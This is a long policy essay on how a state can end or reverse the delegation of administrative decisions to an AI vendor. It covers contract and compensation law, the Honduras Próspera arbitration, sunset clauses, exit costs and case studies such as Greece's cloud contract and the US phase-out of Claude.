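Removing a minister is the least direct method, since the successor inherits the same platform and contract. It is most useful when a minister ignores a repeal or hides the error figures. In the United States, Congress can remove a cabinet member only by impeachment and conviction, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

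### Why a repeal can leave a debt

Suppose the example state's parliament repeals the act that lets the platform issue licences. The platform then has no legal authority to refuse anyone a licence. But the ministry promised the vendor $40 million a year for five years, and repealing the act doesn't necessarily cancel that promise. The vendor can argue that it is ready to do the work and that the state is preventing it from doing so.

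In Britain, no parliament can bind its successors. If an act prohibited its own repeal for 20 years, the next parliament could repeal the prohibition along with the rest of the act. Parliament can even cancel a debt if the act's wording is clear enough. In 1964 Britain's highest court ruled that the state owed compensation to Burmah Oil, whose installations British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the claim retrospectively.

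A British government that treated a software firm this way today would probably face a case under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. It would also get fewer bids, or more expensive ones, for its next contract.

Ministers can't cancel debts like this, but some of their promises aren't legally valid. *Fetters on Prerogative Powers* (Perry, 2015) describes the best-known British case, *The Amphitrite*. During the First World War, the government assured a Swedish shipping company that its ship could leave again if it brought cargo to a British port. The authorities then refused to let it leave, and the company sued. The judge found no valid contract, because the government can't "fetter its future executive action" in matters that concern the welfare of the state.

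A ministry probably couldn't use *The Amphitrite* to avoid paying an AI vendor. The judge made an exception for commercial contracts, and buying software is clearly commercial. In 2013 a Canadian court applied a similar distinction after Ontario failed to give the province's First Nations a promised seat on a lottery commission's board. Ontario argued that a contract couldn't limit its power to make appointments, but it lost because the deal was about sharing a casino's profits. By the same reasoning, the promise to pay $40 million a year would bind the ministry, but a promise never to take licensing back from the platform might not.

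The future of the British rule is uncertain. Perry notes that the UK Supreme Court, without mentioning *The Amphitrite*, has since let the government bind itself absolutely through a policy. Perry prefers the Canadian approach, because a government holds its powers for the public good and can't know in advance what that good will require.

### Compensation in the United States and France

Under American law, the government can change the law and still have to pay for breaking a promise. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the federal insurer of savings banks lacked the money to close all the failed ones, so regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, the healthier institutions could count "supervisory goodwill", an accounting item with no cash behind it, towards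 the capital they had to hold.

In 1989 Congress prohibited this. Three institutions that had relied on the promise no longer met the capital rules, and regulators seized two of them. All three sued, and the government argued that it couldn't have contracted away Congress's power to legislate, and that a law passed for the general public can't breach a contract.

The Court ruled for the institutions by seven votes to two, but the seven justices disagreed about the reasoning. Four read the contracts as agreements about risk, in which Congress remained free to change the rules but the government promised to bear the cost if it did. The other three thought the government had clearly promised to regulate the institutions in a particular way and had to pay for breaking that promise.

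In a later savings and loan case, the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld damages for a law that had removed benefits the government had promised, but limited the damages to what the original contract provided. A ministry should therefore be careful about offering an AI vendor a stable legal framework in exchange for a lower price. The promise costs nothing in the year the ministry makes it, which is why savings and loan regulators who were short of cash found it attractive. A later parliament may have to pay damages if it breaks the promise.

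In France, a public body can end an administrative contract for a reason of public interest even if the contract doesn't mention this right. It doesn't need a vote in parliament, and it can't validly waive the power. The firm is normally compensated for its losses and the profit it would have made, unless the contract sets a different amount. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled that a public body may not agree to pay far more than the firm has lost. This rule would be useful in a small state, where a departing government might otherwise protect a favoured vendor with an enormous exit fee.

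### Honduras's privately governed zones

Honduras first tried to create autonomous economic regions with a 2011 law. Its Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2012, and two months later Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. In 2013 Congress amended the constitution and passed a new law for zones known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The court upheld the new framework in 2014.

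ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) describes how the zones worked. ICSID is the World Bank body that administers disputes between states and foreign investors, and CAFTA-DR is a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The zones ran their own administration, but national law still applied to matters such as defence, elections and passports. A national committee approved each zone, and an official called the technical secretary governed it.

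The 2013 law allowed a technical secretary to sign "legal stability agreements" with investors. If Congress repealed the law, it would remain in effect for the period in the agreement, which had to be at least ten years.

Erick Brimen, an American entrepreneur, and several partners founded the company Honduras Próspera in Delaware in 2017. On December 29 of that year, it applied to create a zone on the island of Roatán, and the committee approved the application the same day. The zone's charter provided for tax incentives, its own police and prisons, and a private arbitration centre.

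In March 2021 the company and the zone's technical secretary signed a stability agreement that was to last until January 2064 or ten years after a repeal of the law, whichever came first. They amended it on November 18, ten days before an election. The opposition candidate, Xiomara Castro, had promised to abolish the zones.

### The repeal and the Supreme Court's ruling

Castro won, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to abolish the zones. This required two decrees. One repealed the 2013 law and took effect when Castro signed it. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it needed a two-thirds majority in two successive sessions, and the second vote never succeeded. For more than two years, the constitution therefore still provided for zones that no longer had a law to govern them.

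In September 2024, the Supreme Court finished what Congress had not by declaring both the 2013 law and the constitutional amendment void from the beginning. A university rector had brought the case three years earlier. The judges unanimously found the zones unconstitutional but voted only eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

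A retroactive ruling against an AI platform would cause trouble for far more people. After two years, the example state's platform would have made 1.2 million decisions, and people would have opened shops and built houses because of them. The enabling act should therefore provide that decisions already made stay valid unless someone successfully challenges them individually. Such a clause might not bind a constitutional court, but it would at least give the court a model for limiting the damage. According to Próspera, the Honduran ruling included some protection for investments and property acquired lawfully and in good faith.

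### Próspera's claim

Many trade and investment treaties let a foreign investor take a state to arbitration, usually before three arbitrators, who can order the state to pay even if its own courts consider the repeal lawful. Próspera began a case at ICSID in December 2022, after the government apparently did not answer two formal letters. The company claimed close to $10.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024).

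Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, but this didn't stop the existing cases. An official in the attorney general's office says in La Prensa's *PGR* (2026) that the withdrawal weakened Honduras, because it had no part in choosing the arbitrators in some of those cases.

Honduras also argued that Próspera should have gone to the Honduran courts first, as a 1988 decree required. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2025. It accepted that the decree had set a valid condition, but found that Honduras had waived it in the trade agreement, which requires investors to give up local proceedings over the same measures before starting arbitration.

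In October 2025 the company reduced its claim to $1.63 billion, about 15% of the original figure. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) estimates that the business would be worth $1.69 billion if Honduras had kept its promises and is worth $63.7 million now. The first figure comes from forecasts of future income, so most of the claim is for business the company had hoped to do. Alternatively, Próspera asks the tribunal to order Honduras to restore the company's rights and pay a smaller sum for losses in the meantime.

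### The arguments on both sides

Próspera's simplest argument is that Honduras promised investors at least ten years of protection after a repeal, then refused to confirm that it would honour the promise. The company also claims 50 years of protection under an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait. The trade agreement with the United States entitles American investors to be treated as well as investors from other countries, so Próspera argues that it can rely on the Kuwaiti terms. It also accuses Castro's government of packing the Supreme Court to get the 2024 ruling. In reply, opponents of the zones can cite the judges whom Congress dismissed in 2012.

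Honduras argues that the stability agreement doesn't bind the republic and that officials never set up the zone lawfully. It also invokes a treaty exception for essential security interests. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) records that the tribunal refused in March to decide these objections separately, because two overlap with the main dispute and the rest wouldn't end the case.

Civil society and Indigenous groups object to the whole system because they believe it puts transnational capital ahead of collective rights and control of territory, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). They also have a reasonable democratic argument, since a 50-year guarantee would bind voters who weren't born when Congress passed the law.

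In El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos argues that the court was entitled to make its ruling retroactive, but that claims like Próspera's have some basis because the investors acted while the law was in force. However, nobody has expropriated their land, and they still have to prove what they lost.

The ten-year promise seems stronger to me than the 50-year claim, because it was in both the law the company relied on and its own agreement. If the tribunal accepts only the shorter period, Próspera's protection ends in April 2032, and the compensation could be much lower than $1.63 billion.

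### Where the case stood in late 2026

No tribunal had awarded Próspera anything by early December 2026. The government of Nasry Asfura, who succeeded Castro in January, brought Honduras back into ICSID on August 16. An arbitration expert quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026) expects a decision in Próspera's case in 2028, six years after the repeal.

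A state can defeat a large claim, but the defence still costs money. In September another tribunal dismissed a $460 million claim by the Mexican firm JLL Capital for lack of jurisdiction, according to La Prensa's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en el Ciadi* (2026). Honduras's two law firms in the Próspera case charged $840,000 in 2025, and the state now uses one of them for $150,000 a year, according to La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026).

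Companies still operate in the zone, and the zone still appoints officials. On September 15 its technical secretary reportedly swore in a "civil prosecutor" with powers over tax collection and public order. State lawyers responded with a criminal complaint accusing both of treason and of usurping public functions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Próspera, which isn't a party to that complaint, proposed talks the next day and offered to attract more than $1 billion in investment if it reached an agreement with the government. The attorney general is willing to listen but insists on enforcing the court's ruling.

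### How a software contract differs

A government can stop an AI platform much more easily than it can close a zone with land, residents and its own police. If parliament ends the delegation, the state's IT agency can cut off the platform's access to the registers the same day. Officials then have to do the work themselves, but the vendor has no territory from which to keep issuing licences.

A software vendor's possible compensation is also smaller and easier to calculate than what Próspera could receive. Próspera's claim depends on forecasts for a city it has mostly not built. A software contract has a price and an end date, so the vendor's lost profit depends mainly on its costs.

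A vendor may be able to use investment arbitration. Tribunals disagree about when a service contract counts as an investment, but Paraguay lost a case over a contract much like one for an AI platform. The Swiss company SGS inspected imports for the government, which ended the contract in 1999 without paying all the bills. In 2012 an ICSID tribunal ordered Paraguay to pay about $39 million plus interest.

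Before signing, the ministry should check which treaties cover the vendor and any subsidiary that might sign instead. It should be especially careful if the vendor also plans to build a data centre in the country, because a building and a tax exemption look much more like an ordinary investment than a software licence does.

The ministry should refuse to sign a stability agreement. The contract can instead provide that parliament may repeal the enabling act at any time, that repeal is not a breach, and that the vendor will then receive a specified amount. The vendor might still be able to go to arbitration, but it would struggle to argue that it had expected anything else.

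### What the example state would owe

Suppose the example state's parliament repeals the enabling act two years into the five-year contract. The vendor has received $80 million and would have received another $120 million.

| What the state has to pay for | Amount |
|---|---|
| All remaining fees | $120 million |
| Lost profit and unrecovered set-up costs | $42 million |
| Lost profit only, at a margin of 20% | $24 million |
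| Unrecovered set-up costs only | $18 million |

The state would owe the full $120 million, or 6% of its annual budget, if it had guaranteed all five years of fees whether or not it used the platform. If it owes only the vendor's lost profit, it subtracts the costs the vendor saves by not doing the work. At a 20% margin, those costs are $96 million, so the state would owe $24 million.

The lower figure is right only if the vendor can avoid all $96 million of those costs. If it has already spent $18 million of that on set-up, it can save only $78 million and loses $42 million. A member of parliament who hears that leaving will cost "only the profit" should ask how the vendor counts its set-up costs.

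If the state revokes the contract, the vendor's income from its next customer may not reduce the compensation the state owes. A building firm that loses one job can send its workers to another, but a software firm can argue that it would have served both customers anyway. The state could reply that the vendor's engineers are scarce and have moved to the new project.

Notice also reduces the compensation. With six months' notice, the state pays $20 million for a service it still receives during that period. The remaining fees are then $100 million, and the lost profit is $20 million. These figures exclude the cost of moving the work elsewhere.

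For a small state, I'd choose the terms in the last row of the table and put them in both the enabling act and the contract. The vendor recovers what it spent, but gets no profit on work it never does. It will probably raise its price to compensate. If the increase is 5%, or $2 million a year, and parliament ends the contract after two years, the state has paid an extra $4 million but avoids paying $24 million for the vendor's lost profit. Over five years, the increase costs $10 million, so it's a poor bargain only if parliament is very unlikely to want to leave.

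### When parliament can't overrule the government

The UAE's Federal National Council has 40 members. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of them, and an electoral college chosen by the authorities elects the rest. The council debates bills and can propose amendments, but if it rejects a bill, the president can still enact it with the approval of the rulers, meeting as the Supreme Council. Members can question ministers but not dismiss them.

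The council therefore can't end the federal AI programme by refusing funds or repealing a law. The Cabinet can end it, probably faster than any parliament could, but it also set the 50% target. Council members can still ask ministers for the delegation level of each service, the error rates, and each contract's expiry date. If ministers published their answers, residents and journalists could check them later.

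Some parliaments have full legal powers but rarely use them, because the president or prime minister controls the majority. In El Salvador, the president's party won 54 of 60 seats in 2024, so the law that carries out the Google agreement is unlikely to face a serious challenge before the next election. In such parliaments, the most useful rights are those that don't require a majority. An enabling act could let a quarter of the members demand an inquiry, and give the national auditor direct access to the logs. It could also let a fifth of the members ask a court to review the delegation, if the constitution allows this. In Albania, a challenge by 39 opposition members to the decrees on Diella failed partly because they couldn't show that the decrees had infringed a power of their own.

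A governing majority can repeal such rights, but only in public. It is therefore best to create them before the first contract, when the government doesn't yet have a failing platform to protect.

### An expiry date or a repeal

If an enabling act has no end date, opponents have to win a vote to stop the delegation, whereas if it expires after two years, supporters have to win a vote to continue it. The difference matters most when neither side can win a vote, because the delegation then continues under an open-ended act but ends when a two-year act expires.

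| Situation | Act without an end date | Act that has reached its expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| The vote is tied | Delegation continues | Delegation ends |
| The two chambers disagree | Delegation continues | Delegation ends |
| The president vetoes the bill | Delegation continues | Delegation ends |
| Parliament is dissolved or too busy to vote | Delegation continues | Delegation ends |

Honduras shows how hard it can be to win the votes needed to end an arrangement. Opponents of the zones never completed the constitutional repeal, even after a unanimous first vote. If the 2013 amendment had expired after eight years, supporters would instead have needed a new majority in 2021 to keep it. An expiry date might not have prevented Próspera's claim, though, because the company could still have relied on a guarantee that lasted longer than the law.

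Expiry dates don't always lead to serious scrutiny. Many surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent and kept extending two others, since renewing them was easier than explaining why they should end. Those two lapsed in March 2020, when the House and the Senate couldn't agree on another extension.

A government can make renewal almost unavoidable by letting the alternative to the AI system deteriorate. If the example state has dismissed its licensing officials, voting against an extension will leave 12,500 licence applications undecided each month. The minister can then present a vote on delegation as a vote on whether shops may open.

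The act can reduce this pressure by limiting the platform to preparing decisions once the delegation expires. For six months, the platform would continue drafting decisions, but none would take effect until an official signed it. Signing licence decisions would take 30 officials, so the ministry would have to keep that many or have a plan for finding them quickly. The act should also require the independent review three months before the vote and prohibit the minister from extending the delegation by order.

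The contract should end when the six months end, so that parliament can refuse an extension without owing the vendor for later years. A vendor that wants five years of income will prefer a five-year contract with a right of repeal, and may offer a discount for it. Members can compare that discount with the $18 million to $120 million that leaving the five-year contract after two years could cost.

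## Taking the functions back from the vendor

Parliament can end a delegation in an afternoon, but the example state still has 2,400 decisions to make the next working day. If a vendor has been making these decisions for two years, the state has to recover its records, find out which rules the platform was applying, and hire people to apply them. It may not have time to do this if the vendor or a foreign government cuts off the platform before it finishes.

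### The order of the work

The timetable below assumes a planned exit over 18 months. The platform keeps drafting decisions during the exit, but only officials can issue them.

| When | Work | What the ministry can rehearse during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Stop all changes to the platform, remove its power to issue decisions, take over the administrator accounts | Two days of work without the platform |
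| First month | Copy data and decision records into another system, start hiring | A full export, and a few old cases rebuilt from it |
| Months 2 to 6 | Write down the rules the platform applies | The same for one type of permit |
| Months 4 to 12 | Test replacement software or another model | A second model on finished cases, twice a year |
| Months 6 to 18 | Return one function at a time to officials | The return of one small function for a month |
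| After the last appeal deadline | Make the vendor delete its copies | Nothing |

The records come first because the later steps depend on them and a vendor is most likely to help while the state is still paying it. Hiring starts in the same month because it takes longest.

### Keeping services running

The ministry should rank its services by how much harm a week's delay would cause. Pensions have to arrive on time, but a café owner can wait for a permit.

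Two emergency powers in the enabling act would reduce the workload. One would let the ministry repeat last month's payment to everyone already receiving a benefit and correct the amounts later. The other would let it extend expiring licences by a year. The example state decides 150,000 licence applications a year. If 60% are renewals, the extension would postpone 90,000 decisions, a year's work for about 54 people.

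Both powers have drawbacks. The state will pay some people who no longer qualify, and reclaiming the money could be harsh if they have already spent it. Licences that depend on a safety inspection, such as taxi licences, shouldn't be extended.

### Recovering the records

After two years, the platform has made 1.2 million decisions. An official may have to defend any of the refusals in court, so the ministry needs the full record of each one.

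Officials can first compare the number of decisions in the registers with the number in the export. If the registers list 1.2 million and the export contains 1.19 million, someone has to find the other 10,000. Officials can then try to rebuild 3,000 randomly chosen cases from the export. Even if all 3,000 are complete, up to about 1,200 of the 1.2 million records could still be unusable, at 95% confidence.

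Unfinished cases are easy to overlook because an export of decisions doesn't include them. If a case takes two weeks on average, about 23,000 are open on any given day. Each open case needs a named official and a deadline before the platform shuts down.

### Rules that exist only in software

The café regulation requires 1.5 metres of clear passage, but the vendor's engineers may have settled dozens of smaller questions, such as whether to accept a drawing that shows two centimetres less. If nobody wrote the answers down, new officials may refuse tables that the platform would have approved.

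Some answers are in the platform's settings and instructions, which officials can read if they have access. Others depend on how a language model interprets the regulation, and no file contains them. Officials can look for these by submitting invented applications that differ in one fact, for example with passages of 1.50, 1.49 and 1.48 metres, or with and without a lamp post. At 24 cents a case, a thousand tests would cost $240. The tests only work while the platform is running, so the ministry should do them every year of the contract.

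The results will be approximate, since a model may treat two similar cases differently. Lawyers also need to decide whether to keep, change or drop each rule they find, because copying all of them could preserve an unlawful practice. When the lawyers drop a rule, the ministry should search the records for people it refused under that rule and offer to reopen their cases.

### Replacing the model and the staff

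A state that wants to keep using AI may only need a different model. The ministry should test the new model as it would a new platform, because it can produce different decisions even with identical instructions.

When a function returns to officials, the ministry can reverse the shadow running, so that officials decide each case without seeing the platform's answer. Once their error rate is no higher than the platform's, the ministry can switch the platform off for that function.

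The example state needs about 360 people to make its decisions if each takes an hour. Suppose it needs another 140 for court filings, supervision, appeals and technical work, or 500 in total. If it has kept 30 experienced officials, and each can train four recruits every three months, they can train the other 470 in about a year. Ten officials could train only 160 in that time, unless recruits began teaching the job soon after learning it themselves.

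A reserve list of retired officials would help. The state could pay 100 of them $1,000 a year each to attend a short refresher course and return in an emergency, which would cost $100,000 a year.

### What the exit costs

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | 18 months at $40 million a year | $60 million |
| Staff | 500 people at $30,000 a year for 18 months | $22.5 million |
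| Migration | Data transfer, replacement software and testing | $20 million |
| Total | | $102.5 million |

The total is about 5% of one year's budget, excluding any compensation to the vendor. The state would have paid the $60 million even if it had stayed with the vendor, so leaving adds $42.5 million over the 18 months.

The total cost depends most on how long the exit takes. Each month costs about $4.6 million in fees and salaries, so a state that had rehearsed well enough to finish in nine months would pay about $61 million in total. The fee could also fall as functions leave the platform. If it fell evenly to zero over the 18 months, the state would save $30 million.

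On the same figures, the 500 staff cost $15 million a year and the platform costs $40 million, so the state would save $25 million a year by leaving, less the cost of running the replacement software. Real wages and fees will differ, but a ministry should make this comparison before it buys a platform. One that saves money in a country with high salaries may cost more than it saves where officials earn $30,000.

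### Greece's expired cloud contract

Governments can become dependent on a vendor without deciding to. Greece's public sector runs many of its systems on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. The main contract, which had been amended nine times, expired on July 31, 2026, while the public consultation on its replacement was still open. These details come from an analysis by former prime minister Alexis Tsipras's institute, published by Dnews (2026).

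The systems kept running, but the tender for the new contract came only in the autumn. The contract is worth €157 million over two years, or up to €235.5 million with an option, and bids are due on December 14, according to InfoCom's *Διαγωνισμός 157 εκατ. ευρώ για τις υπηρεσίες Microsoft Azure στο Κυβερνητικό Νέφος* (2026). Bidders need experience with a contract that included more than €50 million in Microsoft cloud licences. The institute had found only one such contract in Greece, the one that had just expired.

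The institute also objected that the draft tender called for at least 3,046 staff-months of engineering work, all of it to move systems into Azure, and had no exit clause. By contrast, a Greek public body's 2024 cloud tender named no provider and required exit support. The body ended up with two suppliers, Amazon and Google.

The institute is a political critic of the government, but EELLAK, a less partisan organisation that promotes open technologies, found the same gap. EELLAK accepted that Greece had to keep the service going, but its statement, carried by InfoCom, noted that the draft's 143 pages never mentioned an exit strategy or data portability. It proposed a live exit test every year. EELLAK also has an interest in the outcome, since it wants 10% of the spending to go to a public cloud that it would help to build.

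The government has defended the project in general terms. Its stated purpose is to keep the existing systems running without interruption and to add capacity, according to InfoCom's *Σε δημόσια διαβούλευση η διακήρυξη για τη συνέχιση του κυβερνητικού cloud* (2026). After a Microsoft outage in November, the digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said Greece combines its own infrastructure with cloud services for less critical data, and that states need alternatives. Dnews reports that the outage mainly affected email and office software.

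The minister wasn't replying to the institute, and the remarks don't explain the missing exit clause. They are also hard to reconcile with the institute's list of systems on Azure, which includes electronic prescriptions and pension payments. Continuity is a good reason not to change suppliers in a hurry, but the government had known the contract's original end date since June 2023, and three years would have been enough to plan and test an exit.

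The problem may continue under the new contract. The opposition party ELAS complains that the tender gives no points for being able to move to another provider. According to Dnews, ELAS also says that the authorities rejected proposals for encryption keys under the state's sole control and for protection against a unilateral cut-off. EU law will help a little by banning cloud providers from charging customers for switching, starting on January 12, 2027, but Greece would still need engineers to do the work.

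### Free licences and fewer officials

Low prices can also lead to dependence. Under a 2026 agreement with the US government, OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month and halves its usage charges. The offer covers federal, state, local and tribal bodies from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028, with no minimum commitment, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

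An agency can leave this agreement at any time, which many software contracts don't allow. But by 2029 its staff may have built much of their daily work around the product. If an agency has 5,000 users and pays $1 million a year for usage at the discounted rate, its bill would rise to $2.9 million at standard prices. It should budget for the higher amount from the start, and keep its instructions and test cases in a form that works with other models.

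Staff cuts are harder to reverse than purchases. The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 posts comes after the civil service grew by 41% in seven years to a record 160,000 people. These figures come from an opinion column by the financial analyst Pavel Dukach, *Эксперимент в Нидерландах*, which adds that the cuts will largely spare the police and defence.

By those figures, the Netherlands would still have about 135,000 civil servants after the cuts, compared with roughly 113,000 before the growth began. But whether the state could take work back from AI depends more on who leaves than on the total. If a benefits office loses its last ten people who can decide a difficult claim, extra staff in another ministry won't help. Before each round of cuts, the government should record how many people can still do each job without the software.

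### When someone else ends the access

A state may also lose access that it wanted to keep. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since an institution can keep its service while one person loses access, but they don't establish whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect Khan. Later that year the court reportedly chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

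Sanctions on one minister or official could disable an account that many others in the ministry rely on. At least two people should therefore hold each administrator account's powers, and the ministry needs a way to contact its staff that doesn't go through the vendor.

Export controls can affect a whole country. The United States reportedly put them on two Claude models in June 2026, and the controls lasted 18 days. If they had cut off the example state's only model, about 29,000 decisions would have piled up in that time.

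### The American order to phase out Claude

The best-documented removal of an AI model from a government began on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because the models were already built into military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

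Some agencies took the functions back quickly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within a week. Three days after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". A ministry should list its dependencies and possible alternatives before it has to remove a system.

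The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude. The model was part of Maven, a system run by the software firm Palantir that organises intelligence and helps identify military targets. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the transition was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reports. In September officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

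The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about eight months after the order, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. The BBC gives the original deadline as the end of August, while MeriTalk gives it as September 29. The BBC found no clear reason for the delay.

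Lawsuits may explain part of the delay. The US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the order in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to change vendors. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

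Palantir and a former defence official disagree about how hard it was to replace Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had replaced it without disrupting operations, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Palantir sells the platform and promotes the ability to switch models, so it has an interest in making the switch look easy. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and the former official, told the BBC that the time it took shows that such models aren't "plug and play". Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published error rates from before and after the change, which would show whether the new models do the job as well.

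The Pentagon had advantages that a small state would lack. It kept its analysts, its data and Palantir's platform, and replaced only the model. It also had several large suppliers competing to replace it. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition and could not technically shut down models already installed on the Pentagon's systems, so Claude could keep working until its replacement was ready. A ministry that uses a model over the internet can lose access to it overnight. If changing only the model took the Pentagon eight months, 18 months for the example state's whole exit could be optimistic.

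### Mozambique and Liberia

Governments were handing core functions to outsiders and taking them back long before AI was an option. Mozambique did this with its customs service after a civil war, and Liberia did the same with parts of its public finances.

| | Mozambique's customs | Liberia's finances |
|---|---|---|
| Who came in | Crown Agents, a British firm | Experts paid by foreign donors |
| Start | 1997 | Agreement signed in 2005 |
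| Powers | Managing the service and its staff | Approving payments jointly with Liberian managers |
| Results | Higher revenue and faster clearance | Revenue more than doubled in about three years |
| What remained | A retrained service, which joined a new revenue authority in 2006 | New financial rules and trained staff, but weak controls at the central bank |

Crown Agents had more power than most vendors would get. Its managers ran the customs service day to day, replaced many of the old officers and trained new ones. A unit in the finance ministry supervised the contract. Revenue rose even as the government lowered its highest tariff. The contract was supposed to last three years, but extensions kept the firm involved into the mid-2000s.

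Corruption continued after the reform. In 2007 and 2008 the economists Sandra Sequeira and Simeon Djankov had cargo tracked through the port of Maputo and found that bribes were paid on about half the shipments. Bribery could have been worse before the reform, so this doesn't prove that the reform failed. But higher revenue was evidently not enough to show that the service was honest.

Liberia's GEMAP programme gave outsiders a narrower power. Donors believed that officials in the transitional government were stealing public money, so they made their aid conditional on new controls. At the central bank, the port, the airport and other bodies, both a Liberian manager and a foreign expert had to sign each payment. Some Liberians objected that this violated the country's sovereignty.

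The programme's effect on revenue is hard to isolate because President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf took office in 2006 with an anti-corruption agenda, peace held, and the United Nations lifted its sanctions on Liberian timber and diamonds. The programme wound down around 2010, when Liberia also received $4.6 billion in debt relief. The central bank had been one of the institutions where a foreign expert had to co-sign. In 2019 investigators from the firm Kroll found serious weaknesses in how the bank had ordered and accounted for new banknotes.

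Both countries at least had staff who knew the work when the outsiders left. Mozambican officers had cleared the cargo under British managers, and Liberian managers had prepared and signed the payments. If an AI platform replaces officials, the government has no such staff when the vendor leaves.

The example state could keep some officials practised at deciding cases without the platform by having them decide one case in ten that way. At an hour each, these 60,000 cases would occupy 36 people and cost about $1.1 million a year, less than a quarter of the cost of extending the exit by a month. The 36 could also train the recruits.
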